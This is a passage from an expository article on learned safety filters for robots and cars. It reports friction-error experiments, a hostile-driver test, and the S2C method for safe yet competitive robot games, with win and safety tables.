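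Sahin and colleagues then gave the filter the wrong friction value. When the true value was 0.92, an error of 0.1 did no harm, but the car left the road in 40 per cent of runs when the assumed value was 0.2 too low and in 43 per cent when it was 0.2 too high. On a more slippery surface, where the true value was 0.72, overestimating it by 0.2 caused failures in 73 per cent of runs and underestimating it by 0.2 caused failures in 17 per cent.

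Assuming too little grip can be dangerous because a model with lower friction does not include a car that responds more strongly to the same steering. Raising the disturbance bound, however, is cautious because the larger bound still includes every smaller disturbance. One remedy for the friction problem is to use the lowest V over a range of friction values. With a range of 10 per cent either side, the simulated car never left the road on the 11 tracks, and at a friction of 0.92 it was about 3 per cent slower.

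### A driver who tries to leave the track

In the physical test, a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of a marked corridor on a closed course. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 0.99 g, close to the limit of its tyres. The filter kept it inside the corridor in every session, including those where Sahin and colleagues set the assumed friction to 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00 instead of the measured 0.92. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, and near the boundary it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

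The hostile driver did not play the adversary's role in the safety game, because the filter could override the driver's commands, whereas the adversary's disturbances act on the car directly. The test therefore shows that the filter can correct dangerous commands on a real car. It is weaker evidence about disturbances, because nobody deliberately pushed the car sideways or changed the surface under it.

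The car did face some disturbance from errors in its own model. Its measured acceleration differed from the predicted limit by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction, and the filter still kept the car in the corridor. But all sessions took place on dry pavement and only two track shapes, and the friction errors were smaller than those that caused failures in simulation. Sahin and colleagues define safety by the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel can cross the line while the car still counts as inside. They describe the learned V as uncertified and report the results as observations, without a formal guarantee.

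### When the robot also has to win

In a race or a ball game, a robot that only avoids failure will lose. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, study contests in which a player loses immediately by breaking a safety rule. They measure a policy by its exploitability, introduced earlier. With J(π, π′) for the robot's average payoff when it plays π against π′, and v for the value of the contest:

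exploitability of π = v − min over π′ of J(π, π′)

For example, a symmetric contest has v = 0. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a policy that wins 40 per cent of games and loses 60 per cent against the opponent that does best against it has an exploitability of 0.2.

Wu and colleagues' method, Safety to Competence (S2C), trains in two stages. First, *MAGICS* trains a safety filter that ignores the contest. Then the task policies play against each other in simulation while the filter corrects their actions. The robot keeps the same filter when it plays for real.

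They prove a theorem about perfect filters, which replace every unsafe action with a safe one and leave every safe action unchanged. If two filtered policies are in equilibrium, so that neither player can gain by changing its own policy, then the filtered actions are also an equilibrium of the original contest when both players are limited to safe actions. Otherwise, a player could gain in the original contest by switching to another safe policy. It could then propose the same actions in the filtered contest, where the filter would leave them unchanged, and gain there too, which contradicts the equilibrium.

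The theorem gives zero exploitability only against opponents who also play safely. A reckless opponent has more options, such as charging at a gap that will stay open only if the robot gives way. The proof also assumes perfect filters, and Wu and colleagues leave open the effect of a learned filter's errors.

### The touchdown games

In the simulated version, two Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 m long and 3 m wide, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If they collide, the robot that was approaching faster is at fault.

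Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four ways of training a single policy both to stay safe and to win. *Early termination* ends a training game at the first violation, and the *penalty* method subtracts points for violations. The other two, *constrained policy optimization* and the *Lagrangian* method, limit the average number of violations. The team also tested each of these four policies with the S2C filter added after training. They ran 31,200 games with each of the nine methods.

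S2C won 76.5 per cent of its games and avoided violations in 90 per cent. Wu and colleagues estimated exploitability as the wins minus the losses of the strongest opponent in the pool, as a share of all games. The result was 0.11 for S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the other methods. S2C did well even against the opponents in the pool that had no filter, which the theorem does not cover.

The 0.11 figure is only a lower bound on the true exploitability, because none of the opponents had trained specifically to beat the finished S2C policy. Training opponents this way against the gameplay filter reduced its survival rate to 3 per cent.

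### Why adding the filter later does not help a robot win

The comparison in which the filter is added after training separates safety from skill. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without the filter to the result with it. In the attack–defence game, a second version, one robot attacks and the other only has to hold its line until time runs out.

| Training method | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe | Attack–defence: wins | Attack–defence: safe |
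|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56% → 51% | 84% → 88% | 68% → 46% | 70% → 69% |
| Penalty | 53% → 54% | 76% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 69% → 77% |
| Constrained optimization | 38% → 41% | 65% → 84% | 22% → 31% | 47% → 71% |
| Lagrangian | 37% → 45% | 69% → 92% | 63% → 50% | 68% → 76% |
| S2C, with the filter throughout | 77% | 90% | 78% | 88% |

In the symmetric game, the filter made every policy safer but changed the win rates by less than 8 percentage points. In the attack–defence game, three of the four policies won less often with the filter. Of these three, the one trained with early termination had a win rate 22 percentage points lower and was no safer.

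Wu and colleagues explain that these policies never experienced the filter's corrections in training. In some situations they propose one unsafe action after another, the filter replaces each one, and the robot makes little progress. An S2C policy trains with the corrections, so it learns tactics that rarely trigger them. It also learned feints and sudden turns earlier than the other policies, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the filter stabilizing the robot while it experimented.

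### Ten rounds in each role against a person

The physical test was an attack–defence game between a Go2 and a human opponent, with tracking devices on both. Each method without an added filter played ten rounds in each role:

| Method | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: safe rounds | Defending: line held | Defending: safe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
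| Penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Constrained optimization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

S2C succeeded most often in both roles. Constrained optimization had a perfect safety record in defence only because the robot wandered across the field without challenging the attacker, which shows why Wu and colleagues measure safety and success together. S2C and early termination differed by only one or two rounds, too few to establish which is better. A robot that was safe in eight rounds out of ten could have a true safety rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

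Unlike a rope or a fixed simulated opponent, a person can notice the robot's habits, invent feints and change tactics between rounds. Wu and colleagues report that training had not included the strategies their human opponent used. The person also moved faster on average against S2C than against the other methods, with a peak speed of 2.1 m/s in defence and 2.4 m/s in attack, so the robot's success did not depend on an easy opponent.

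A person can miss an attack that a worst-case adversary would find, so a round the robot survives shows only that this person did not find a winning attack that time. People also have reasons to avoid colliding with a robot, so they may never try the attacks that matter most.

The three unsafe S2C rounds are more informative about a worst-case claim than the seventeen safe ones. Each violation disproves the claim for the learned filter if the person stayed within the limits that the filter assumes; otherwise, the claim did not apply to that round. The number of safe rounds cannot show which explanation is correct. In the rope test, a force gauge recorded whether each pull stayed below 50 N, which made it possible to distinguish the two explanations, at least for the size of the force.
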